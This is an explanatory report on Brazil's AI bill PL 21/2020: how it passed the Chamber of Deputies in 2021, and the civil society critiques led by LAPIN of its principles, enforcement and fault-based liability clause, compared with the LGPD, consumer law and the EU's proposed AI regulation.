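# LAPIN and the civil society case against Brazil's AI bill PL 21/2020

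## What was PL 21/2020, and how did it pass the Chamber so quickly?

PL 21/2020 was a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) to create a general legal framework for artificial intelligence. Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy from the state of Ceará and a member of the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), introduced it in February 2020. Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná, rewrote it as rapporteur, the member who examines a bill and recommends a text to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress. The Chamber passed her version on 29 September 2021. The bill never became law because the Senate shelved it in December 2024, when it passed a different AI bill.

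Much of the opposition outside Congress came from digital rights organisations, including LAPIN (Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet), an independent research and advocacy centre on digital policy in Brasília. LAPIN issued a technical note on the bill the day before the vote. It belongs to the Rights in the Network Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, or CDR), a network of Brazilian digital rights organisations that had 51 members in 2022. These groups objected that the bill stated principles without enforceable duties and weakened liability and existing rights. They also objected to how the Chamber passed it.

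### The ten articles

The version sent to the Senate, available in English as the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), has ten articles. Article 1 says the law sets foundations and principles for developing and applying AI in Brazil, plus guidelines for public authorities. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that works from human-set goals, can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and makes predictions, recommendations, categorisations or decisions. The law does not cover automation that only follows predefined parameters. Article 3 gives the aims, such as economic development, competitiveness and better public services. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, including free enterprise, human rights and self-regulation through codes of conduct, and Article 5 lists eight principles, including transparency, non-discrimination and security. Under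 Article 6's guidelines for any later regulation, the state should write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary", act sector by sector, match its intervention to the risk, consult the public, assess the impact of new rules and, unless another law provides otherwise, base liability on fault. Article 7 covers ways to promote AI, from research investment and training to regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out new products and rules). Under Article 8, sectoral bodies would monitor how operators manage risk, recognise self-regulatory institutions and "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities". Article 9 reserves legislation and regulation on AI to the federal government, and Article 10 brings the law into force 90 days after publication.

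Article 4 of the bill lists among its foundations alignment with the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018), and with the Consumer Protection Code. The liability guideline in Article 6 depends on a distinction Brazilian lawyers draw between subjective and objective liability. Under subjective (fault-based) liability, an injured person must prove negligence or intent to receive compensation, while under objective (strict) liability, the person responsible owes compensation even without proof of fault.

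Bismarck's original bill had sixteen articles. Canziani's ten-article version was a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a rapporteur's rewrite that the house votes on in place of the original. Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) set out the contents of the original in *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, having analysed it in 2021 for a research centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank. Two of the original's articles dealt with the rights of people affected by AI and how to defend them, and another listed the duties of those who develop or operate it. Canziani's version drops those headings and gives the power to create rights and duties to the sectoral bodies of Article 8. The bill's official description in the Chamber's records also changed, from "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI in July 2021 to "foundations, principles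 and guidelines" for its development and application by late September.

### From introduction to the floor

Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, dates the bill's introduction to 4 February 2020 and lists two approvals by the Chamber, on 6 July and 29 September 2021. In the July vote, deputies approved only a request to consider PL 21/2020 under the urgency procedure, not the bill itself. The Chamber's official summary of that sitting, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (2021), lists party spokespeople giving their positions on the request. The urgency procedure takes a proposal straight to the floor, as Jornal do Tocantins explained in a report on another bill, so the full house can vote without waiting for the committees to finish their work.

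At the same sitting, the Chamber also dealt with urgency requests for a bill on sports law, a bill on vaccine priority for pregnant and breastfeeding women, and a prize for women in science. Urgency was evidently an ordinary tool for managing the agenda, and nothing in the summary suggests that the AI bill received special treatment. Talíria Petrone, speaking for the left-wing Socialism and Liberty Party (PSOL), did complain about the process, asking the Chamber's leadership to publish its agendas with proper notice.

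A public hearing followed on 8 July, two days after the urgency vote. By then the Chamber had four AI bills before it, which it was processing together, and the Senate had three more. According to an account from ABES, the Brazilian software industry association, researchers and industry bodies alike urged Congress to be careful, though for different reasons:

- Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of information technology companies, opposed any regulation at all. Sebben argued that the LGPD and the consumer code already covered several of the bills' points and that more rules would strain a fast-moving sector.
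- Ítalo Nogueira of Assespro, another industry federation, wanted lawmakers to regulate the use of AI and leave research and development alone, with lighter punishments and more public support.
- Fábio Cozman, who directs the AI centre at the University of São Paulo, pointed out that the European Union expected to debate its own proposal for two or three years. Even defining the terms was hard, Cozman said.
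- Gustavo Rodrigues of IRIS, a research institute on the internet and society, described an "abyss" between ethical promises and the discriminatory use of AI, and asked for a debate on rights and obligations.

ABES's representative, Loren Spíndola, wanted changes to the text but thought a federal framework would bring legal certainty, since some state assemblies had already started working on AI laws. Article 9 of the final text addresses this concern by reserving the subject to the federal government.

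Another speaker was Paulo Curado, who chaired a national network for AI innovation. His slides for the hearing, *Inteligência Artificial*, described regulation as a subject still under full discussion and listed the maturity of methods for detecting and reducing bias among its difficulties. Canziani, the rapporteur, said the urgency vote was partly meant to give the subject prominence, and assured participants that there would be a great deal of dialogue and listening "so that the text is ripe for voting".

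Outside experts did send in detailed proposals. Bruno Bioni, founder of the data protection organisation Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at a hearing of the Chamber's science and technology committee. The organisation then submitted a written contribution, its *Nota Técnica* (2021), with a table of suggested wording. Salomão and colleagues also made line-by-line suggestions, while criticising the route the bill was taking.

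Canziani presented the substitute text on 28 September. LAPIN's technical note carries the same date. The Chamber voted the next day.

### The session of 29 September 2021

The Chamber's summary of the sitting, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021), lists in order who spoke and on what. The house first considered a motion to take the bill off the day's agenda. Spokespeople for six parties gave their positions, and the motion evidently failed, because Canziani then delivered the rapporteur's report from the floor. The house next considered a motion to postpone the debate by one session. Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party (PT), the largest party of the left, supported it, saying that the text needed adjustments. The general debate nevertheless went ahead.

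Canziani defended the text as a compilation of the best foreign practice, with risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. Canziani also warned that failing to approve the bill that day would hold back investment, according to Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers the Brazilian Congress. After the debate, Leo de Brito withdrew the PT's remaining obstruction motions, which are procedural requests a party can use to slow a vote, and the PT switched its position to yes. Bismarck thanked him. The PT probably switched after some bargaining over the wording. Deputies voted on a *subemenda substitutiva global*, the usual name for a rewrite that a rapporteur offers in response to floor amendments, so parts of it may have been newer than the 28 September text.

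The vote was 413 to 15, according to *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021), a client bulletin from the law firm TozziniFreire. The PT and the centrist MDB supported the bill, and PSOL was the only party to oppose it. Petrone acknowledged that the text had improved but, as The Rio Times reported, asked for more public hearings and a longer debate like the one that preceded the Civil Rights Framework for the Internet, Brazil's basic internet law of 2014.

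The Chamber then voted on two amendments separately from the main text, which Brazilian procedure allows at a party's request. The official summary lists them as plenary amendments 2 and 3. Congresso em Foco instead mentions a "highlight no. 4", perhaps because requests for a separate vote have their own numbering. According to the press accounts, the house rejected both amendments. One would have required anyone developing a high-risk AI system to carry out an impact study beforehand, and the report would have been public. This was amendment 2 if the news site described the amendments in the order of the votes.

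Accounts of the other amendment differ. Congresso em Foco described it as providing mechanisms for users to participate effectively, to prevent AI programs from discriminating, while TozziniFreire described it as covering diversity measures in the public administration. Both could be describing the same provision on who has a say in how public bodies adopt AI, but that is a guess.

The impact study was the more important of the two. Earlier versions of the bill had allowed federal, state and city authorities to request impact reports, which would have documented a system's life cycle and the safeguards at each phase. Canziani's text dropped that power and left a narrower one in Article 6. If the government finds high risk in a specific case, it may ask for information on security and prevention measures, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. The PT's amendment would have gone further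 than either version by requiring the study without waiting for an authority to request it, and by making the results public.

After those votes, the Chamber moved on to a cooking-gas subsidy for poor families and a ban on killing dogs and cats in animal control centres. It sent the AI bill to the Senate the next day.

### The dispute over speed

The Chamber voted on the bill nearly twenty months after Bismarck introduced it, but critics object to the speed of the final stage. Deputies adopted the urgency procedure on 6 July, before the hearing of 8 July, and voted on a rewritten text about a day after it appeared. Critics also say the Chamber ignored their warnings.

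Well before the final text existed, Salomão and colleagues objected that urgency was incompatible with the broad debate the subject needed, because Brazil did not yet have even a minimal consensus on it. They called for further hearings, public consultations and a dedicated working group. For comparison, they cited the European Commission, which had received 1,215 contributions before it published its proposed AI regulation in 2021, including 352 from businesses and trade associations and 160 from civil society respondents. Article 6 of the Chamber's bill would hold regulators to a similar standard, requiring them to hold a public consultation, with broad prior disclosure, before adopting rules that affect AI systems.

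The bill's defenders could answer that debate had taken place. Specialists with differing views spoke at hearings, Canziani had promised to widen the discussion despite the urgency, and almost twelve weeks passed between the July hearing and the substitute text. Industry groups backed Canziani's substitute text in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), arguing that Brazil needed to move ahead with a framework that would support new products and investment.

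This is partly true. The Chamber did hear critics, and the text changed between July and September in ways that even PSOL's spokesperson partly welcomed. Contact with experts was also closer than the word "ignored" suggests. When the bill passed, Bismarck publicly thanked Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had signed the technical note by Salomão and colleagues that called the urgency procedure incompatible with proper debate. It is also hard to describe the vote as one faction forcing a bill through, since the majority of 413 included the main party of the left.

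But the hearing of 8 July concerned the earlier bills, and the text that passed was new in structure and much of its content. Nobody outside the Chamber could have studied ten rewritten articles, consulted their members and persuaded a deputy between 28 and 29 September, unless they had seen drafts in advance. A technical note published on 28 September had almost no chance of changing the result. Canziani kept the promise of dialogue, at best, only in the stages before the rewriting. It seems more accurate to say that the warnings were overruled than that they were ignored, because the PT brought a request for more time and a proposal for mandatory impact studies to the floor, and the Chamber went ahead without either.

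The argument that Brazil could not wait is the weakest part of the defence. Concern about diverging state laws is a reason to pass a federal law reasonably soon, and investors may well prefer clear rules, but neither point explains why the Chamber had to vote that Wednesday, when the motion to postpone would have delayed the vote by only a single session. The Senate did not formally read the bill until 3 February 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), so the Chamber could have given the public several more weeks with the new text with little or no effect on the timetable.

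## Did the bill protect rights or only state principles?

LAPIN's technical note of 28 September 2021 discussed the principles in Canziani's substitute text. *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (Picolo, Buarque and colleagues, 2022) later explained that the note did so because Bismarck and Canziani had both said at the hearings that they wanted a framework of guiding principles. The 2022 contribution was LAPIN's submission to the Commission of Jurists, the expert body that the Senate's president created that year to draft a substitute for the pending AI bills. By then LAPIN thought the debate needed to narrow and mature, and it turned to other subjects, such as precaution, transparency and risk.

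The detailed case against the bill's principles appears in documents from 2022. One is *Promoting irresponsible AI* (2022), a commentary published on 14 February on the website of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party. A note at the end says that its writers worked independently of the institutions they represent, so it does not stand for the position of the foundation or of LAPIN. Another is the submission that Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, 2022) made to the Commission of Jurists on 30 June. Cynthia Picolo, LAPIN's director, sent both this submission and LAPIN's own on the same day, and was also a contact person for the coalition's working group on AI. The CDR's arguments are therefore probably close to LAPIN's, although they carry the names of all the coalition's members.

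### Three principles and the data protection law

According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary, the bill restated existing LGPD duties in a weaker form. The commentary discusses three of the eight principles in the bill's Article 5.

The first is non-discrimination. The LGPD prohibits anyone from processing personal data for illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes. The Chamber of Deputies text defines non-discrimination as "mitigation of the possibility" of using AI systems for such purposes. A company that only halves a risk of discrimination has still mitigated it. This wording may make sense for developers, who cannot control what every buyer does with a system and can only make misuse less likely. But the principle also applies to operators, who can simply refrain from discriminating.

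The second principle is the "pursuit of neutrality", which the bill defines as "recommendations for agents" to find and reduce biases "contrary to the provisions of current legislation". Read literally, this covers only biases that some other law already forbids, so Congress would have been recommending that companies comply with the law. A defender could reply that the existing prohibition still applies and the recommendation is for engineers to look for bias before it harms anyone. Looking for bias at that stage is sensible, but the bill does not require it.

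Transparency is the third, and here the bill does use the word "right". People would have a right to clear, accessible and accurate information about the use of AI in three cases:

- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot;
- on the identity of the person or company responsible for operating the system;
- on the general criteria that guide the system, "when there is a potential for a relevant risk to fundamental rights".

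The commentary criticizes the bill for requiring transparency only where there is a high risk to fundamental rights. Only the third case has a risk threshold, and that threshold is a potential for "relevant" risk, not high risk. The other two apply to any AI system. The chatbot rule also covers systems that use no personal data, which fall outside the LGPD.

The third case still matters most to someone who wants to challenge a decision, and the LGPD is more generous in that case than the bill. It entitles people to clear and easily accessible information about the processing of their data. They can also ask about an automated decision whenever it affects their interests, without having to show a risk to fundamental rights. (The commentary places this rule in Article 21 of the LGPD, but it is in Article 20.) Both the bill and the LGPD protect commercial and industrial secrets, so that protection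 does not explain the difference.

### A refused loan

LAPIN warned that credit scoring can limit access to loans and even to pensions. Suppose a bank rejects a loan applicant because of an algorithm's score. The table compares what the applicant could ask for under the LGPD with what the bill would have offered if it were the only law.

| What the applicant wants | LGPD | PL 21/2020 alone |
|---|---|---|
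| To know who is responsible | Information on who processes the data | The name of the company operating the system |
| To know the criteria | Information on the criteria and procedures behind the automated decision, except trade secrets | The system's general criteria, except trade secrets, and only if there is potential for a relevant risk to fundamental rights |
| To get the decision reviewed | A right to review if the decision was fully automated | No such right |
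| To object to discrimination | A prohibition on discriminatory processing | A principle of mitigation and a recommendation to look for bias |

The row on criteria does not separate information on how a system works in general from information on why it refused credit to a particular person. Picolo and colleagues make this distinction, and also mention counterfactual explanations, which tell people whether changing one factor would have changed the result. If the bank replied that it considers income, payment history and length of employment, it would have disclosed its general criteria, but the applicant would still not know whether a slightly higher income would have been enough.

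The bank could also dispute whether the applicant is entitled to even that much, because the bill does not define what counts as a relevant risk to fundamental rights, and a refused loan might not qualify. A regulator might have defined the phrase later, but until then the applicant would probably have had to argue the point in court.

The LGPD also has limits. An early version of its Article 20 would have required a person to carry out the review, but Congress upheld a veto of that rule, so a bank can have a second algorithm check the first. The right to review also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank employee makes the final decision after looking at the score, the applicant may lose that right. The bill's transparency rule has no such restriction, so it could have given the applicant a little more protection here.

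### Does the harmony clause answer the charge?

The applicant could have relied on both laws, since Article 4 calls for alignment with the LGPD (*harmonização* in the Portuguese text of the Câmara dos Deputados). None of the bill's ten articles repeals or amends the LGPD. TozziniFreire Advogados (2022), in a letter to the Commission of Jurists on 10 June, took this to mean that the LGPD applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. If so, the applicant keeps every right in the middle column of the table, and the commentary goes too far when it says that Brazil would "end up hampering" people in exercising their data protection rights.

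The clause is less helpful if the two laws conflict. A bank accused of discrimination could argue that Congress chose to require only mitigation in a later law specifically about AI. A judge might well reject this argument, but the clause makes harmony a goal without establishing which rule prevails. Canziani's text is more careful with consumer law, since Article 6 expressly preserves the Consumer Protection Code's rule on compensation when an AI system harms a consumer. A similar sentence about the LGPD would have removed most of the doubt.

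Harmony with the LGPD also cannot help where the LGPD does not apply. The law exempts data processing that serves only public security or criminal investigation, and the commentary's most troubling example comes from policing. Among the people whom police detained in 2019 using facial recognition, and whose skin colour was recorded, 90% had darker skin. This figure does not measure how often the software was wrong, and without the equivalent share for ordinary arrests, it is unclear how much the technology added to existing bias in policing. But the example does show where a weak principle would have mattered most, because the LGPD had no stronger rule to support the bill's AI principles when a police camera wrongly matched someone.

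### Enforcement

The bill sets no penalties for a company that ignores the principles in Article 5, and it creates no regulator. The CDR argued that oversight requires obligations and sanctions for breaching them, and that any regulator set up under this text would have nothing to enforce. Data Privacy Brasil had already objected in 2021 that principles with little legal force lack enforcement and oversight. The note by Salomão and colleagues (FGV, 2022), on the bill's original version, had also included a heading on missing penalties.

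The bill does contain some duties. Its principle of "responsible innovation" requires those who develop and operate AI systems to adopt the law's provisions, document how they manage their systems internally and take responsibility for the results. This reads like an obligation, though one limited by each agent's "participation, context, and available technologies". TozziniFreire also treated two of the transparency rules, on the operator's identity and the system's general criteria, as specific obligations and asked the Commission of Jurists to delete them, which suggests the firm thought they would have some effect.

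The bill has no way to make anyone comply. Article 8 sets no deadline for the sectoral bodies to establish duties, and Article 6 discourages them from writing specific rules. Under Article 4, codes of conduct "may serve as indicative elements of compliance", so a company could help write its industry's code and then cite it as evidence that it follows the law.

By 2020, at least 173 public and private initiatives around the world had set out ethical principles for AI. In *Insufficiency of Ethical Principles for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2022), Silva and Garrote argue that some technology companies used the language of ethics to fend off binding rules, a practice known as ethics washing. One of their examples is an external advisory council that Google dissolved about a week after announcing it, when employees petitioned against one of its members. They thought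 the Chamber's bill risked repeating this failure in law. They also feared that leaving rights and duties to each sector would fragment the debate and give people uneven protection.

All these critics compared the bill with the regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. That proposal bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. High-risk systems must have a risk management process and be checked against the rules before they go on the market. Picolo and colleagues also point to the proposal's public database of AI systems and its requirement that users receive enough information to interpret a system's output.

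Both texts are "risk-based", but in different senses. The European proposal sets companies' obligations according to the level of risk, while Article 6 of the bill uses risk to help decide whether the state should intervene at all. Regulators must weigh a system's risks against its possible social and economic benefits, and against the risks of similar systems that do not use AI. This is a reasonable requirement for regulators, but it imposes no duties on companies until a regulator acts.

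The critics regarded the European text as an unfinished model. Silva and Garrote mention complaints that its list of prohibited practices was too short and its impact assessment requirements too weak. The CDR was also unsure whether Brazil needed a new AI authority. It questioned whether creating a new regulator for each new technology works well, but worried that a law without an independent body would not be enforced.

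### The case for general principles

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024) describes a debate in which some people wanted self-regulation with minimal state intervention, while a large group of scholars, lawyers and civil society organisations thought this was not enough. The first group had a serious argument, most of which appears in the industry manifesto and TozziniFreire's letter.

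ABES pointed out in its manifesto that there was no international agreement on how to regulate AI in September 2021. Europe's own proposal was still far from becoming law. There was more agreement that regulation should start from risk, and the manifesto's signatories thought Canziani's principles balanced innovation with fundamental rights in line with the recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If Brazil had copied detailed European rules then, it might have locked in provisions that Europe later changed.

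TozziniFreire Advogados added that detailed obligations would become outdated as technology changed, and that the same obligation could suit one industry and obstruct another. The firm said existing authorities could fill in the detail. It listed the regulators for telecommunications, insurance and securities, the central bank and the competition authority, all of which were already dealing with AI in their own fields. Some also had experience with regulatory sandboxes. A new AI regulator, the firm argued, would have to learn each field from scratch.

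The firm argued that no AI system is perfect, so a duty to eliminate all bias would be impossible to fulfil and would discourage development. The firm was right about a duty that strict, but a law can instead require a company to test for bias, record what it finds and correct serious problems. The firm opposed some of these intermediate steps too. It wanted formal impact assessments to be optional, and it did not want the law to give anyone the power to order audits, because an audit might expose trade secrets. (Its passage on impact assessments cites articles from an earlier version of the bill, so the firm was evidently not working only from the text the Chamber had passed.) Elsewhere in the letter, it was more open to safeguards, suggesting that the law add respect for human rights to its aims and apply the precautionary principle where possible.

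The point about sectors is convincing for the refused loan, since the central bank already supervises lenders, but much less convincing for facial recognition in policing or software that screens job applicants, which no authority on the firm's list oversees.

Following the OECD's AI principles is also a weaker defence of the bill than it sounds, because they are a non-binding recommendation and countries that adopt them still have to decide how to put them into effect. A law that largely restates them postpones that decision.

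A law can be worded broadly enough to age well and still include enforcement. The LGPD combines general principles with individual rights and a supervisory authority. The CDR cited the Consumer Protection Code of 1990, which businesses resisted at first but later accepted. More than thirty years after Congress passed that code, TozziniFreire's own letter relies on it for the rules on AI products that harm consumers.

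The definition of AI in Article 2 drew the same disagreement. TozziniFreire approved of it as broad enough to survive changes in technology. The CDR thought it too vague to apply, particularly the test of whether a system can "learn to perceive and interpret the external environment", and doubted that the law needed to define AI at all. Article 2 also lists systems based on logic as examples of AI, which is hard to reconcile with its exclusion of predefined automation. If the bank scored its applicants with a fixed formula instead of a learning system, the law might not apply, even though the applicant would receive the same refusal.

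### What the CDR wanted to keep

The CDR asked for a broad revision of the bill but wanted to keep some of it. It welcomed the two foundations that Canziani had added at the end of Article 4. One concerns free competition and abusive market practices, and the other is the harmony clause, which also covers competition law. The CDR argued that a dominant company can use AI to entrench its position. Algorithms can help firms in the same sector coordinate prices, since they can monitor and adjust offers very quickly, and large firms can afford tools for influencing consumers that small competitors cannot. The CDR expected companies to defend themselves by saying that nobody knew what the algorithm was doing, so it wanted the law to go further and set objective criteria for AI-related violations of competition law.

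The CDR also supported the copyright exception in Article 5, under which using protected texts and databases to train AI systems does not infringe copyright as long as it does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. Text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections to find patterns, often involves copying protected material. The CDR cited research from 2022 that ranked Brazil's 1998 copyright law among the most restrictive in the world for this kind of use. The European Union and Japan had already created exceptions.

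The CDR gave the example of Helder Nakaya, an immunologist who used a collection of photographs to train an algorithm that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease with an ordinary microscope. If researchers had to find and pay the owner of every image, the CDR argued, projects like this would probably be impossible. It asked Congress to add "other intellectual works" to the exception to make clear that it covered images. It also argued that mining does not harm authors, because it extracts information from a work without offering the work itself to the public. This argument was easier to defend in June 2022, before the widespread use of image and text generators that can compete with the people whose work they were trained on.

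A developer sued for copyright infringement could have relied on this exception directly in court, whereas the principles on discrimination and bias would have needed a regulator to take effect.

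## Would the bill have made it harder to be compensated for harm caused by AI?

The bill's liability clause, Article 6(VI), also depended on someone acting later, because it is one of Article 6's guidelines for future rules. In the Chamber of Deputies text it has four elements:

- Liability rules for the "agents" who develop and operate AI systems should rest on fault, which the injured person has to prove.
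- This preference gives way where another law provides otherwise.
- The rules should take account of each agent's actual participation and of the specific harm to be avoided or repaired.
- They should also consider how agents can show compliance through "reasonable efforts" in line with international standards and best market practices.

Bismarck's original bill did not favour fault-based liability. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022) write in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* that it only made agents answerable for an AI system's decisions as the law provided and according to their functions. They also find the word "agents" too vague, since designers, programmers, operators and users can all influence what a system does.

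### A rule or a recommendation?

The critics disagreed about what the clause would do. The Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary treats it as establishing a fault-based regime, under which anyone harmed by an AI system would have to trace the mistake to a particular person and prove fault. Schreiber (2022), a professor of civil law in Rio de Janeiro, argued in *Consulta Pública*, a letter to the Commission of Jurists, that the clause would create no regime. The letter called it an unusual "recommendation" from today's legislators to future ones, who could ignore it.

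Schreiber's reading fits the text better because two existing laws already "provide otherwise". Article 927 of the Civil Code imposes strict liability when an activity, by its nature, creates a risk to other people's rights, and the Consumer Protection Code does the same for defective products and services. Judges could have kept applying both under the bill. Schreiber's main complaint was that the clause guided future lawmakers away from strict liability, which Brazilian law would favor for a technology like AI if it favored any rule.

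Even as a recommendation, though, the clause could have influenced courts, and it would probably have led to a gradual shift in favour of defendants. Article 927 does not list the activities that count as risky, so a judge has to decide, and a company could have argued that Congress, in a later law specifically about AI, wanted liability to rest on fault. The clause would also have guided the sectoral bodies that had to establish "responsibilities" under Article 8. A regulator cannot override the Civil Code, but it could have defined the reasonable efforts that a company would then cite in its defence.

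### Why fault is hard to prove

LAPIN objected to the clause in its June 2022 submission to the Commission of Jurists. It argued that some harm comes from ordinary carelessness, such as failing to update software or leaving a system open to tampering, but that systems that learn can also cause harm their developers did not expect. If even developers struggle to understand how a deep learning model works, an outsider has little chance of showing who was negligent. Several companies may also have contributed to the product.

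One of LAPIN's examples is Gaak, a robot in a predator-and-prey experiment at an English science centre. Staff left it unattended for 15 minutes. Although nobody had programmed it to escape, it got out of the arena, found an exit and was hit by a car in the car park. This is a weak example, because leaving the robot unattended looks like plain negligence.

LAPIN's smoke detector is more useful. Suppose a detector in a smart home stays silent during a fire because of a software error. LAPIN pointed out that proving the error would require a careful analysis of the code and of how well it suits the hardware. What else the homeowner would need to establish depends on the liability rule:

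- **Under a fault-based rule**, the homeowner must also show that someone was careless, for instance that the manufacturer skipped a test that a competent company would have run.
- **Under the Consumer Protection Code**, carelessness is irrelevant. The dispute is about whether the detector had a defect, meaning that it was less safe than people could expect.
- **Under Article 927's rule on risky activities**, even a defect is unnecessary if the harm came from an activity that is risky by nature.

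Nelson Rosenvald, a specialist in civil liability, explained the difference between the last two rules at a hearing of the Commission of Jurists on 13 May 2022, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The difference matters because LAPIN's example concerns the difficulty of proving a defect, which strict liability does not always remove. LAPIN also noted that an AI system can cause harm while working as designed, in which case it may have no defect in the usual sense.

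The British Post Office scandal shows how long a software error can stay hidden. Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, describes how the Post Office bought the accounting program Horizon in 1999. When the screen froze and a branch operator pressed "enter" again, the program recorded another payment. Courts convicted more than 900 operators of offences such as theft and fraud, and Gastaldo reports that the defect came to light only after 16 years. Horizon was not a learning system, and an error in one would presumably be even harder to investigate.

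### Would the homeowner have lost out?

The homeowner bought the detector as a consumer, and paragraph 3 of Article 6 keeps strict liability for harm to consumers. The CDR also recognised that consumer law would still govern these cases, but complained that the bill left consumers with the burden of proof.

LAPIN's objection to paragraph 3 was narrower and more convincing. Under the bill, a supplier would compensate consumers only "within the limit of their effective participation in the harmful event". LAPIN saw this as a new restriction on the Consumer Protection Code. If one company made the detector and another wrote its software, the manufacturer could argue that it owed only part of the compensation, or none. The homeowner might then have to pursue the software company and work out how much each company had contributed to the harm. A judge could have avoided this result, because the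 same paragraph says that the consumer code's terms apply. But Congress had no reason to add the limit if it wanted to leave the code unchanged.

### What LAPIN wanted instead

LAPIN thought the law should not decide in advance that liability was always fault-based or always strict, because the right rule could differ between a consumer purchase, a contract between businesses and an employment relationship. It recommended deleting the clause, along with the paragraphs on consumers and public bodies. The liability rule would then depend on the type of AI, the risk it created, its degree of autonomy from humans and who was involved.

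These criteria closely follow an amendment that Deputy Bohn Gass proposed on the day of the Chamber's vote, but the Chamber did not adopt it. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto report that critics of the clause later suggested the same wording to the Senate. LAPIN also thought Congress did not need to change liability law yet, because judges could adapt the existing law to AI.

All four speakers on the hearing's liability panel opposed a general fault rule. One of them, Schreiber, compared a single regime for AI to a single regime for every use of medicine. Gisela Sampaio, a law professor and practising lawyer, said that when a fully self-driving car causes an accident, the manufacturer's position differs from that of the owner, who may only have been a passenger and whose liability might depend on whether they had skipped a software update. A doctor who follows a medical app's advice, Sampaio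 said, remains responsible for the treatment. Sampaio preferred not to have a single rule even for the companies behind these products, but would have chosen strict liability if forced to pick one.

No one on the panel defended the clause, so its agreement is weak evidence of how lawyers in general saw the question. Deciding case by case also means that a company may not know which rule applies until it is in court. But Article 927 already leaves some of that uncertainty in Brazilian law, and the clause would have added to it by recommending fault-based liability without specifying when other laws prevailed.

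### A wrongful arrest

The Böll commentary's main example is a person arrested because facial recognition software misidentified them. It says the clause would put an "enormous burden" on such people if they sought compensation.

This is mostly wrong. Article 37 of Brazil's Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, strictly liable for harm their agents cause. Paragraph 4 of Article 6 of the bill repeats this rule, as LAPIN acknowledged, and an ordinary law could not have abolished it anyway. Gastaldo, a state attorney in São Paulo, cites decisions by the state's court of appeal and the Supreme Federal Court as settled case law that the state is strictly liable for arrests based on mistaken identity. The arrested person would need to prove that the arrest harmed them, but not that a police officer or programmer had been negligent.

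The protection already had a gap before the bill. Rosenvald warned at the hearing that some courts still require proof of fault when the state fails to act. A government lawyer might describe the mistake as a failure to check the match, although the arrest itself is clearly an act.

The clause could have mattered more in a claim against the company that supplied the software. Paragraph 4 lets the state recover its costs from the person responsible only in cases of intent or fault. Unless the contract with the supplier gave the state a better claim, the public might have paid for the supplier's error.

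### Who would have been worse off?

The table compares the position of six people or businesses before the bill with its probable effect.

| Who suffers the harm | Existing law | Probable effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of a defective smoke detector | Strict liability for suppliers | Still strict, but each supplier might owe only its share |
| Pedestrian hit by a self-driving car | Strict liability, because the consumer code treats bystanders as consumers | The same possible limit |
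| Person arrested after a false match | Strict liability for the state | No change in a claim against the state |
| Patient whose doctor followed an app's bad advice | Usually fault for the doctor, strict liability for the app's supplier | No change for the doctor, a possible limit for the supplier |
| Job applicant rejected by biased software | Strict liability if a judge considers the activity risky | A stronger argument for requiring proof of fault |
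| Business harmed by another company's AI | Often the same question of risk | A stronger argument for requiring proof of fault |

The job applicant and the business had the most to lose, because neither could easily rely on the exceptions for consumers and public bodies. Rosenvald argued that discrimination is an inherent risk of some AI systems, so strict liability should apply even if nobody would call the activity dangerous. An applicant could have used this argument under existing law. Under the bill, the employer could have replied that Congress preferred fault-based liability. The applicant might then have had to show what was wrong with the software's training or testing, using records held by the employer or its supplier.

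The CDR feared that when anti-competitive conduct harmed businesses, a general fault rule would strengthen the defence that nobody knew what a pricing algorithm was doing. It took this defence seriously because it might be true. The danger was probably smaller than the CDR suggested, since Brazil's competition law of 2011 already applies to companies' anti-competitive acts regardless of fault, and so is another law that "provides otherwise". The CDR's argument is stronger for individual managers, who are liable under the same law only if they were at fault.

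### The case for fault

On 27 October 2021, a group of jurists sent the Senate an open letter against the clause, warning that victims would find it practically impossible to prove fault. Another group replied on 22 February 2022 in Consultor Jurídico, a legal news site. According to Gastaldo, they argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in AI and use it.

Gastaldo also summarises a fuller version of this argument that Eduarda Chacon Rosas published in 2024, after the debate had moved on to another bill. Rosas argued that strict liability discourages experiments, delays useful technology in fields such as health and education, and puts Brazil at a disadvantage to countries with more flexible rules. Large companies can bear the cost more easily than start-ups, so the market may become more concentrated.

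The clause's wording also suggests an argument about fairness. A small developer who supplied one component and tested it properly arguably should not pay as much as a company that ignored warnings. Rosenvald also wanted courts to treat companies that had taken exceptional precautions more favourably, but within strict liability.

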